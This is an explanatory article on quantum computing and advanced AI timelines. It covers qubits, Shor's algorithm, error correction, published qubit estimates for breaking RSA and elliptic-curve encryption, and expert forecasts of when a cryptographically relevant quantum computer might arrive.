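# Quantum computing and advanced AI: whether they arrive together and how they might combine

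## What are the two technologies, and what would it mean for them to arrive together?

A quantum computer stores and processes information in quantum states, such as those of single atoms or small superconducting circuits. Artificial intelligence (AI) now mostly means programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can then write, reason, program computers and help with research. Both exist already, but forecasters try to predict when much stronger versions will arrive: a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption that protects the internet, and AI able to do most research and economic work. Their forecasts for the two fall in roughly the same years, so people ask whether the two will arrive together and what would follow if they did.

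### How a quantum computer computes

An ordinary computer works on bits, each either 0 or 1. The quantum counterpart of a bit is a qubit, which is described by two numbers called amplitudes, one for the outcome 0 and one for the outcome 1. When neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition. Measuring it gives 0 or 1 and destroys the superposition. The chance of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude. A group of n qubits has an amplitude for every possible string of n bits, so fifty qubits have 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, about a quadrillion, but measuring them gives only fifty bits.

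That limit contradicts the popular account that a quantum computer tries every possible answer at once. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this account the "fundamental misstep" of popular writing about quantum computing. Measuring an equal superposition of all possible answers gives a random one, which an ordinary computer could also pick.

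The main resource in quantum computing is interference. Amplitudes can be negative (in general they are complex numbers), so two contributions to the same outcome can cancel. For example, a standard operation called the Hadamard gate turns a qubit in state 0 into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1. It turns state 1 into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1. If a qubit starts in state 0, measuring it after one gate gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the gate is instead applied a second time before measuring, the two contributions to outcome 1 are +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The two contributions to outcome 0 are both +1/2, which add to 1, so the measurement gives 0 with certainty. Two coin tosses can't produce this result because probabilities are never negative and so can't cancel.

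A quantum algorithm arranges such cancellations on a large scale, so that the contributions to each wrong answer cancel and the contributions to the right one add up. Its designer has to do this without knowing the right answer, and in fewer steps than an ordinary computer needs. Peter Shor found a way to do it for factoring whole numbers in 1994. Researchers have since found other such algorithms, but each depends on special mathematical structure in the problem.

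Careful institutions also use the "all at once" shorthand. In *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes processors that sift through many solutions simultaneously, and it lists the traveling salesman problem (finding the most efficient route through a set of destinations) among the likely uses. Aaronson uses the same problem as an example of one that almost all experts believe a quantum computer could not solve quickly by trying every route. Quantum computers might still offer a modest gain on such problems, so the two accounts are closer than they look, but only Aaronson's fits the rules of measurement. In *The Limits of Quantum Computers*, he expects exceptional speed at only a few specific tasks.

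A quantum computer is a specialized machine. In *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, the physicist Chad Orzel (2025) gives the example of a puzzle game for phones. A quantum computer could run the game, but it would go through the same steps as the phone and take far longer over each one, because no quantum hardware flips bits nearly as fast as an ordinary chip. Orzel thinks quantum computers and AI have almost nothing to do with each other. He grants that AI and quantum mechanics both consist largely of linear algebra, but doubts that a quantum computer can speed up the kind AI uses. He is right that quantum computers are specialized, but his conclusion about AI is less certain, since it depends on particular algorithms and on how hard it is to get ordinary data into a quantum state and an ordinary answer back out.

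### Quadratic and exponential speedups

A quantum speedup describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, so there is no single figure for how many times faster a quantum computer is.

With a quadratic speedup, the quantum method takes about the square root of the number of steps the classical method takes. To find one marked entry in an unsorted list of a million, an ordinary computer may have to check all million. Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum search method, takes roughly a thousand steps. With an exponential speedup, the number of classical steps grows exponentially faster than the number of quantum steps. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps with the classical method and n² with the quantum method. At n = 10, the classical method takes 1,024 steps and the quantum method takes 100. At n = 50, they take about a quadrillion and 2,500.

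The difference matters a great deal when quantum steps are slow. Suppose each takes a million times as long as a classical step. Searching a million entries then takes a thousand times longer on the quantum machine, and the two machines take the same time only at a trillion entries. In the exponential example, at n = 50, the quantum machine is still about 450,000 times faster.

All such comparisons are with the best known classical method. Aaronson points out that conjectured quantum speedups have repeatedly disappeared when someone found a classical algorithm with similar performance.

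### Physical and logical qubits

Qubits are fragile. A stray electric field or a warm object nearby can act as an accidental measurement and destroy a qubit's superposition. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reports that in 2024 the best machines with many qubits made about one error in every thousand two-qubit operations, while many applications need fewer than one in ten billion.

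Error correction is the only known way to close that gap. Engineers spread the information of one reliable qubit, called a logical qubit, over many physical qubits, which are the individual atoms or circuits of the hardware. They cannot check for errors by reading each physical qubit, because reading destroys the state. The widely used surface code avoids this problem by arranging two kinds of physical qubit on a grid, as *Design of a Quantum Error Correction Decoder Exploiting Temporal Parallelism* (2026) explains. Data qubits hold the logical state. Each measurement qubit checks two or four neighboring data qubits against one another without revealing their individual values. An error flips the results of nearby checks, and an ordinary computer, called the decoder, uses the pattern of flipped results to infer where the error probably happened.

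Error correction helps only when the physical error rate, p, is below a threshold, t. The logical error rate is roughly proportional to (p/t)^((d+1)/2), where d is the code distance, a measure of the code's size. Each increase of d by two therefore divides the logical error rate by about t/p when p is below t, whereas a larger code raises the logical error rate when p is above t. One logical qubit takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits.

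Google's 2024 experiment was the first clear demonstration of a surface code below the threshold. Its largest code had distance 7 and used 101 physical qubits, 97 from the formula and four more to remove a particular kind of fault. The logical qubit failed 0.143% of the time per cycle of correction, and each increase of 2 in distance cut the error by a factor of 2.14. At that rate, lowering the error to one in ten billion, a reduction of about 14 million times, would take 22 such increases. The code would then have distance 51 and need 5,201 physical qubits for each logical qubit. If better hardware raised the factor to 10, eight increases would be enough from the same starting error, and each logical qubit would need 1,057 physical qubits. These estimates assume that no new kind of error appears. Google's team did see one in tests of a simpler code, where bursts of errors hit many qubits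 together about once an hour, from a cause the team did not yet understand.

Other groups have since seen larger codes perform better on different machines. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) describes the effect on an IBM superconducting processor that outside users can access over the cloud. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005% on Quantinuum's Helios processor and suggests that reliable machines may need far fewer qubits than people had thought. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios*, puts the average gain on Helios at about twelvefold per step and regards speed as the constraint now.

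The number of physical qubits needed per logical qubit varies. *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026) notes that correcting any single error takes at least five physical qubits, and the largest experiment it reviews used up to 96 logical qubits at distance 4. A second review, *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing: Principles, Routes, Progress, and Challenges* (2026), cites a ratio of about two physical qubits per logical qubit, but only for storing information. Running long calculations on logical qubits is much harder, and a machine that corrects errors fast enough to do this is called a fault-tolerant quantum computer.

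### Encryption and the machine that could break it

Public-key encryption lets people who have never met exchange secrets. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private a second key that unlocks it. The scheme is safe as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one. In RSA, a common system, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes more effort. For RSA-2048, where the product has 617 digits, the best classical attack needs about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026). Elliptic-curve systems use a different problem that is also easy in one direction and hard in the other, and Shor's algorithm solves both problems efficiently.

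A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) can break widely used public-key encryption, such as RSA-2048 or 256-bit elliptic curves, in a practical amount of time. Żarski and colleagues estimate that one would need one thousand to a few thousand logical qubits, and hundreds of thousands to millions of physical qubits. Quantum computers in 2026 have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits.

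Systems in which both sides already share a secret key are much safer because the quantum speedup against them is smaller. Against AES-128, a standard cipher of this type, a quantum attacker gets only a quadratic speedup from Grover's algorithm, which reduces a search of 2¹²⁸ possible keys to about 2⁶⁴ steps, mostly run one after another. At one step per microsecond, that would take nearly 600,000 years.

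Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable public-key systems with ones that run on ordinary computers and that experts expect to resist quantum attack. NIST published its first three finished standards for these systems in 2024. Nobody knows an efficient attack on them, classical or quantum, but there is no proof that none exists.

The arrival date of a CRQC matters long before it comes, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. NIST and others call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Health records or state secrets may need protection for decades, and new encryption has historically taken 10 to 20 years to reach most systems.

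### How AI models learn, and the milestones that forecasters use

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. To set their values during training, the computer runs the model on some examples, scores its mistakes, and calculates for every parameter whether a small change up or down would reduce the error. It then moves each parameter slightly in the better direction, which is called a gradient step. In a toy model with one parameter w and an error of (w − 3)², starting at w = 5, the slope is 4. A step of one tenth of the slope moves w to 4.6 and cuts the error from 4 to 2.56. Real training adjusts all the parameters together and repeats the process many times.

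The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers then refine the model, partly by rewarding good answers. Recent gains have also come from letting models compute for longer during use, so that they reason in steps before answering. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to the same report. One chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, while a hundred thousand such chips would take about twelve days.

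Transformative AI is the broadest milestone. The foundation Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. People kept reading this as something smaller, so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history. The industrial revolution had a far larger effect than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death and both world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that other writers still apply "transformative" to effects on business or surveillance that fall far short of Open Philanthropy's definition. It would also be hard to say in which year a change on that scale had arrived.

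Forecasters therefore usually track something narrower. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a ladder of milestones, and defines the lower rungs by what an AI company would choose to give up:

- An automated coder exists when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is the definition that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use.
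- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

Definitions have changed over time. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, from 2025, defined a superhuman AI researcher as a system that could do the best human researcher's job, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Forecasts from different years may therefore use the same term for slightly different events. This milestone also concerns work inside AI companies, and the wider economy could take longer to change.

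### What counts as overlap

A forecast of this kind spreads probability over many years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. He has since moved to earlier dates, but the forecast still shows how much uncertainty a single year would hide.

Let A be the date of a chosen AI milestone and Q the date of the first CRQC. Overlap is the probability that the two dates fall within w years of each other, P(|A − Q| ≤ w). This probability is defined only for a specific milestone and value of w.

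Two technologies can have the same median forecast arrival date and still be unlikely to arrive together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 40% chance of arriving in 2028, 20% in 2032 and 40% in 2040. Both medians are 2032. If the dates are independent, the chance that they fall within three years of each other is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16, or 36%. If the same causes always made both early or both late, the chance would be 100%, even though the individual forecasts would be the same. Such causes could include a boom in technology investment, or AI that helps to design quantum hardware.

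The forecasts in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so any overlap calculated from them depends on the same assumption. There is also some chance that the overlap never happens, since NIST treats it as uncertain whether quantum computers will ever break present-day encryption.

Overlap is a matter of timing. It doesn't settle which technology comes first, whether one speeds up the other, or what the two do in combination. AI might arrive fifteen years before a CRQC and halve the remaining wait, which would be a strong influence with no overlap. Both might arrive in the same month, yet the quantum computer might be of no use for training AI. They could also combine even if they arrived many years apart. Someone who stored encrypted messages in 2026 might decrypt them with a quantum computer in 2040 and have an AI system read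 them all.

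## How large a quantum computer would break today's encryption?

The number of qubits needed depends on the encryption system, the attacker's hardware and how long the attacker is willing to wait. In 2019 the leading estimate for RSA-2048 was 20 million physical qubits. Estimates from 2026 range from about one million, on hardware that resembles existing chips, to about 23,000, on hardware that nobody has built. All of these estimates are based on Shor's algorithm.

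### Shor's algorithm, worked through for the number 15

Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding how often a certain sequence of remainders repeats, then using a little arithmetic to get the factors from that.

Take N = 15 and choose a base that shares no factor with it, such as 7. Then multiply by 7 again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by 15:

- 7¹ is 7.
- 7² is 49, which leaves 4.
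- For 7³, 4 × 7 is 28, which leaves 13.
- For 7⁴, 13 × 7 is 91, which leaves 1.

The next power leaves 7 again, so the sequence 7, 4, 13, 1 repeats with period 4.

Since 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It is also a difference of two squares, so it equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. Neither 48 nor 50 is a multiple of 15, so each must contain one of 15's prime factors. The greatest common divisor of 15 and 48 is 3, and that of 15 and 50 is 5. An ordinary computer finds greatest common divisors quickly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

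Some bases, such as 14, don't reveal the factors of 15. Dividing successive powers of 14 by 15 leaves remainders of 14, 1, 14, 1, so the period is 2 and the two numbers to test are 13 and 15. Their greatest common divisors with 15 are 1 and 15, which are only the trivial factors. For a product of two different odd primes, a random base works at least half the time, so if one fails, you can try another.

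Only one step, finding the period, needs a quantum computer. Finding it for 15 takes four multiplications by hand, but for RSA-2048 the period can have hundreds of digits, and no computer could list that many powers.

The quantum computer starts with an input register, here of four qubits, in an equal superposition of the exponents 0 to 15. It computes the matching remainders in a second register. If measuring the second register gives 4, the input register is left in an equal superposition of the exponents that produce 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and 14. Their spacing is the period, but measuring the input register now would give only one of them, at random.

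The machine therefore first applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform. The amplitude of each possible outcome y is then the sum of four complex numbers, one for each exponent e. We can picture each number as an arrow turned through e × y/16 of a full circle. For y = 1, the four arrows point a quarter-turn apart and cancel. For y = 4, they make 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 turns, so they point the same way and add up. The arrows also line up for y = 0, 8 and 12, and cancel for all the remaining values.

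The measurement therefore gives 0, 4, 8 or 12, each with a one in four chance. Dividing by 16 gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The denominator of 1/4 and 3/4 is the period, 4. The denominator of 1/2 is 2, which an ordinary computer rejects as the period because 7² doesn't leave a remainder of 1. A result of 0 doesn't help find the period. If the measurement gives 0 or 8, the quantum computer runs again.

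The speed comes from combining this interference with a fast way to compute large powers. The circuit starts with 7 and squares repeatedly to get 7², 7⁴, 7⁸ and so on, then multiplies together the powers needed for the exponent. The total work grows roughly as the cube of the number of bits. The work for the best known classical method, the general number field sieve, grows faster than any fixed power of the number of bits, though nobody has proved that a fast classical method can't exist. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 bits multiplies the number of demanding quantum operations by about six, according to *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025). By the standard formula for the sieve, the same increase multiplies the classical work by nearly a trillion.

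A similar procedure breaks elliptic curve cryptography. The public key is two points on a curve, P and Q, where Q is P added to itself m times and m is the secret. *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The quantum computer puts two registers into superpositions of numbers k and ℓ, computes k copies of P plus ℓ copies of Q, applies the Fourier transform to both registers and measures them. An ordinary computer then works out m from the results.

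Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys that are equally hard for a classical computer to break. For example, a 256-bit elliptic-curve key matches a 3,072-bit RSA key. The shorter length makes elliptic-curve keys easier for a quantum computer to break, because the resources a quantum attack needs depend mainly on key length.

### How researchers build a resource estimate

The 2025 estimate for RSA-2048 by Craig Gidney of Google Quantum AI is a good example because he sets out every step. He assumes a square grid of superconducting qubits in which each qubit interacts only with its nearest neighbors and one operation in a thousand goes wrong. He also assumes that the machine completes a round of error checks every microsecond and that its control system takes ten microseconds to react to a measurement.

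Gidney begins with the number of logical qubits. Shor's original algorithm would need an input register of 4,096 qubits for RSA-2048. A later method shortens it to 1,280 but requires running the computation about nine times. Researchers had also long assumed that arithmetic on 2,048-bit numbers needed another register of at least 2,048 qubits. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher avoided this by calculating with remainders modulo many small primes. For example, 99 is the only whole number from 0 to 220 that leaves 8 when divided by 13 and 14 when divided by 17. Gidney's circuit handles one 21-bit prime at a time and keeps only the leading 33 bits of the answer, so he needs 1,399 logical qubits in all.

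Among the operations the machine must perform, Toffoli gates use most of the computing resources. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. The surface code can't perform this gate directly, so the machine has to prepare "magic states" in parts of the chip that serve as factories, and each gate uses them up. Gidney counts 6.5 billion Toffoli gates for the whole job, or about 700 million per run.

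The length of the computation determines how much error correction it needs. Gidney allows for 1,600 logical qubits running for 12 hours at a million rounds of error correction per second, or 69 trillion chances in total for a logical qubit to fail. If the probability of failure is one in 10¹⁵ each time, about 93% of runs finish without a logical error. Reaching that error rate requires a surface code of distance 25, in which each active logical qubit occupies 1,352 physical qubits, including some space around it. Idle logical qubits can share some of their protection, so they need only 430 physical qubits each.

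| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Idle storage | 1,280 | 550,400 |
| Active storage | 131 | 177,112 |
| Workspace and magic-state factories | room for 126 | 170,352 |
| Total | | 897,864 |

To estimate the running time, Gidney starts with the six factories, which together produce one magic state for a Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds. The largest addition in the circuit needs 32 of these states, which takes 800 microseconds. Cleaning up afterwards takes at most another 800 microseconds, and Gidney rounds the total up to 2 milliseconds. All the operations together take about 12 hours per run. The job needs 9.2 runs on average and takes 4.96 days, including an allowance for runs lost to logical errors. He reports "less than a week" and "less than a million" qubits to leave room for inefficiencies he hasn't simulated.

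The result depends heavily on the hardware's speed. If every round took a millisecond and the rest of the machine slowed in proportion, the same design would need almost 14 years.

### From 20 million qubits to under one million

Google's machine would still be far smaller than earlier researchers expected. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* cites a 2012 estimate of one billion physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lowered the estimate to 20 million, using the same assumptions about error rates, speed and layout that Gidney used in 2025.

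The 20-fold cut in qubits since then came mainly from remainder arithmetic, denser storage of idle qubits and smaller magic-state factories. Part of the cut trades a longer run for fewer qubits. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 6.7 million qubit-days, and 897,864 qubits for 4.96 days is about 4.5 million, a reduction of only a third. Still, needing fewer qubits matters more than a shorter run to someone who wants to decrypt stored messages, because they first need a large enough machine.

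Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about the hardware, and so far he has been right. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, November 2026) speeds up his circuit. The calculations for different primes look up table entries at the same address, so the new version does one lookup for several primes at once. On Gidney's hardware model, it takes 2.66 days with 997,192 physical qubits, or 16.2 hours with 3.18 million. Gidney's own circuit takes 3.10 days in Sharma and Lau's timing model, so the smaller version cuts the time by only about 14%.

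### Smaller machines on different hardware

The much lower numbers come from replacing the surface code, the type of qubit or both.

A surface code stores one logical qubit in each patch of the grid. Quantum low-density parity-check (QLDPC) codes store several in one block, but they need connections between qubits that are far apart. *The Pinnacle Architecture*, published in February 2026 by Webster, Berent and colleagues at the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum, describes a design that would use these codes to break RSA-2048 in about a month with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits. One block in the design holds 16 logical qubits in 1,020 physical ones, or about 64 each, at distance 24. A surface code of that distance needs 1,151 physical qubits for each logical qubit. Both approaches also need qubits for processing and magic states, so the saving for the whole machine is proportionally smaller.

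Google's researchers soon objected that this design would be demanding to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) points out that some qubits would need connections to ten others, which a flat chip can't provide, and that nobody had simulated the codes extensively or found efficient decoders for them. Iceberg addressed some of these objections in September. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (Webster, Peham and Cohen, 2026) redesigns the machine for superconducting chips, whose wiring can't change after manufacture. No qubit needs more than eight connections, but the total rises to about 120,000 qubits for the same one-month running time. Another release in October lowered the estimate for superconducting chips to 99,000 qubits and 5.0 days, according to *Pinnacle Architecture*,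 an analysis on the website PostQuantum. The article still treats long-range connections, fast decoding and long-term stability as more important than the number of qubits.

Neutral atoms suit such codes because lasers can move them to bring distant qubits together. But Babbush and colleagues estimate that basic operations on neutral atoms, like those on trapped ions, are 100 to 1,000 times slower than on superconducting circuits. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports estimates from the company Oratomic that breaking RSA-2048 would need about 100,000 atoms and 97 days, and that breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve would need 26,000 atoms and ten days. Oratomic also showed that Shor's algorithm could run on as few as 10,000 atoms, though it would then take years. Sharma and Lau estimate that the most compact versions would take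 25 to 110 years to break RSA-2048.

The smallest practical estimate for RSA-2048 uses cat qubits, which are superconducting circuits that store information in two opposite oscillations of an electromagnetic field. Qubits are subject to two basic kinds of error: bit flips, which exchange 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the sign of one amplitude relative to the other. Adding photons to a cat qubit makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit flips are rare enough to ignore, the error-correcting code has to correct only phase flips and can be much smaller.

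In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (October 2026) specified the position and schedule of each qubit in a cat-qubit machine that would break RSA-2048. Most of the team work at Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits. They estimate that the machine would need 22,593 cat qubits and take 3.14 days. A phase-flip rate of 0.1%, twice what they assume, would raise this only to 25,673 qubits and 3.63 days.

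The estimate's weak point is that each qubit would have to go about 100 years, on average, without a bit flip. A single run of the three-day computation uses 22,593 qubits for 7.84 hours, which adds up to 20 qubit-years, so even at that rate about one run in five would contain a bit flip. The researchers acknowledge that even two months would be far longer than anyone has measured. If cat qubits lasted only about an hour between bit flips, an extra layer of error correction would bring the total to about 45,000 qubits. That would still be a small machine, and 45,000 seems the more useful figure.

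### Elliptic curves and Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography in minutes. One of their circuits uses at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. By comparison, Gidney estimated that breaking RSA-3072, which is about as hard for an ordinary computer, would take 19 billion Toffoli gates.

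The running time follows almost directly from the number of gates. If the control system needs 10 microseconds per gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23, including the 50% the researchers add for overhead. The first half of the computation doesn't depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do it in advance, and the second half would then take 9 to 12 minutes. A Bitcoin transaction waits about ten minutes on average before the network records it, and during that time a thief who worked out the private key could redirect the money.

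Google published its earlier circuits in full but kept the new ones secret. Babbush and colleagues argue that detailed instructions could now help attackers, whereas defenders need to know only what resources an attack would require. Google consulted the US government before publishing, according to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*.

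To back up its numbers, the team published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why. The proof covers the part of the algorithm that needs the most computation, a circuit that adds two points on the curve. A public program takes the secret circuit, tests it on 9,024 inputs and counts its qubits and gates. The test inputs are generated from a cryptographic hash of the circuit, so the team couldn't choose easy ones. Anyone can check that the program ran properly and that the circuit passed, without seeing the circuit.

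In April 2026 the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in the software to forge a proof that the original checker accepted, for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains how. One bug let a gate run without being counted. Another let the circuit use the same qubit as both input and output of a gate, which erases information in a way that no quantum circuit can. Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits stresses that the attack doesn't affect Google's scientific results.

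The secret lasted about two months. On June 1, Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, congratulated André Schrottenloher, of the research center Inria in Rennes, on openly publishing circuits that need similar resources. Schrottenloher had worked out the main idea from Google's earlier papers. Gidney, who helped write the proof, now thinks "we should just publish openly," because announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find.

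Others kept improving the circuits. Żarski and colleagues describe an open competition, ECDSA.fail, to improve the circuit for adding two points. By late July, the best entry used 1,151 logical qubits and about 1.3 million Toffoli gates. Google's proof gave upper bounds of 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates for one circuit, and 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates for the other, though the competition counts resources somewhat differently. The published half-million figure may therefore already be too high for the same hardware. Schrottenloher's result also supports the estimate better than the proof did, because other researchers can inspect his circuit.

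### What the estimates take for granted

The table compares the main estimates, all of which assume that each round of error checks takes one microsecond and that the control system reacts in ten microseconds.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Error rate | Connections and other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% | Flat grid, nearest neighbors |
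| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | 0.1% | Flat grid, nearest neighbors |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | RSA-2048 | 997,192 | 2.66 days | 0.1% | Flat grid, nearest neighbors |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | about a month | 0.1% | Long-range connections that change during the run |
| Webster and colleagues, September 2026 | RSA-2048 | about 120,000 | about a month | 0.1% | Up to eight fixed connections per qubit, some long-range |
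| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05% (phase flips) | Two facing chip layers; one bit flip per qubit per century |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | about 45,000 | at least 3.14 days | 0.05% (phase flips) | As above, but one bit flip per qubit per hour |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 0.1% | Flat grid, four neighbors |
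| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | about 1 hour | 0.05% (phase flips) | Two facing chip layers; one bit flip per qubit per century |

A smaller machine isn't necessarily easier to build. Babbush and colleagues think half a million qubits on a flat grid may be a more realistic goal than 100,000 with complicated wiring, because the wiring could make it harder to keep errors low. Google builds flat grids, so it has a stake in this argument, but the concern is reasonable. A slower machine would also need more qubits to finish in the same time. With rounds of a millisecond and the same 0.1% error rate, the original Pinnacle design would need 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month.

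*Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that Gidney's estimate also assumes every qubit on the chip works. Real chips have defects. A dead qubit can't take part in error checks, and a dead coupler, the component that links two qubits, stops that pair from interacting.

*Certifying quantum code and circuit distances at scale* (2026) examines how junction failures affect a chip for the "gross code", a QLDPC code that IBM researchers developed. The chip has 288 qubits, each with two Josephson junctions (tiny superconducting components), and 864 couplers, each with three. All 3,168 junctions have to work. If each has a 99.9% chance of working, independently of the others, every junction works on only about 4% of chips, compared with about 73% if the chance is 99.99%.

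Throwing away every imperfect chip would be expensive, so engineers want codes that tolerate some damage. A perfect gross-code chip running the standard sequence of checks has a certified distance of at least 10. With three dead checks, only 8.5% of the simulated chips kept that guarantee, although almost all of the rest were still certified at 9. With eight dead checks, 39% had a certified distance of 8 or below. A designer can compensate with a larger code. In Gidney's layout, increasing the distance from 25 to 27 would make each active logical qubit about 16% larger.

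Defects can also slow the computation. According to *Automated Compilation Including Dropouts* (2025), the leading method for working around them doubles the number of sequential steps in each round of error checks. The paper presents a replacement that usually keeps the number of steps the same or raises it by half. Defects therefore seem likely to raise the estimates moderately, provided that they stay rare and scattered.

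### How far the best machines have come

Quantum computers in late 2026 have at most a few thousand physical qubits, and those with the best-tested error correction have far fewer. Google's main processor grew from 72 qubits in 2022 to 105 in 2024, according to a presentation at PQCrypto 2025. Gidney's design needs several thousand times as many. Neutral-atom groups can assemble much larger arrays. Manuel Endres's group at Caltech has trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one, but that array had not yet run a computation when Physics World described it.

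The gap in logical qubits looks smaller. The largest neutral-atom experiment had 96 of them, and Gidney's circuit uses 1,399. But Gidney's design needs a code distance of 25, while those 96 had a distance of only 4 and Google's single logical qubit had a distance of 7.

Error rates are the hardest part of the comparison to interpret. The best physical qubits already come close to the 0.1% that most of the estimates assume, and Google describes that figure as only slightly below what its machines achieved in 2025. But near the surface code's threshold, a slight difference in error rate greatly changes the number of physical qubits needed. If each increase in code distance reduced errors only as much as in Google's 2024 experiment, reaching Gidney's target of one failure in 10¹⁵ would take a distance of 81 and about 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, nearly ten times his figure. Quantinuum's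 Helios, which uses trapped ions, gains far more from each increase in distance. But trapped ions are slow, so a design that takes days on superconducting chips could take years on them.

The longest computations are also still short. In the same 2024 experiment, Google's decoder kept up with a distance-5 logical qubit for up to a million cycles, or about one second, while the qubit only stored information. A single run of Gidney's circuit would last 43 billion cycles and perform about 700 million Toffoli gates on logical qubits. The decoder took 63 microseconds on average to deliver its results, while the estimates assume the whole control system responds within ten.

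A machine that can break RSA-2048 is far beyond present ones, so Pappalardo and colleagues suggest a 512-bit version of an older key-exchange system as an intermediate target. Ordinary computers can already break this version, but a quantum attack on it would use all the same components as an attack on RSA-2048, with 208 logical qubits instead of more than a thousand. On their hardware, the attack would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes.

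## When do experts expect such a quantum computer?

Forecasts from 2026 mostly place the first CRQC in the 2030s or 2040s, with a small chance that it arrives before 2030. These forecasts come from expert surveys, models of hardware progress, company plans and prediction markets. Many of the forecasters sell quantum computers or protection against them, so the source of each forecast matters.

### The yearly expert survey

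The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body for the financial industry, has published a survey on this question every year since 2019 with the security company evolutionQ. The latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, came out in March 2026. Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it was that someone would build a CRQC, defined as a machine able to factor a 2048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. The average estimate was 28 to 49% within ten years and 51 to 70% within fifteen.

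Each expert chooses from a fixed list of options, such as "neither likely nor unlikely", which covers 30 to 70%. The range runs from the average of the chosen options' bottom ends, 28%, to the average of their top ends, 49%, so it isn't a margin of error. If all 26 experts had chosen "neither likely nor unlikely", the published range would have been 30 to 70% despite their agreement.

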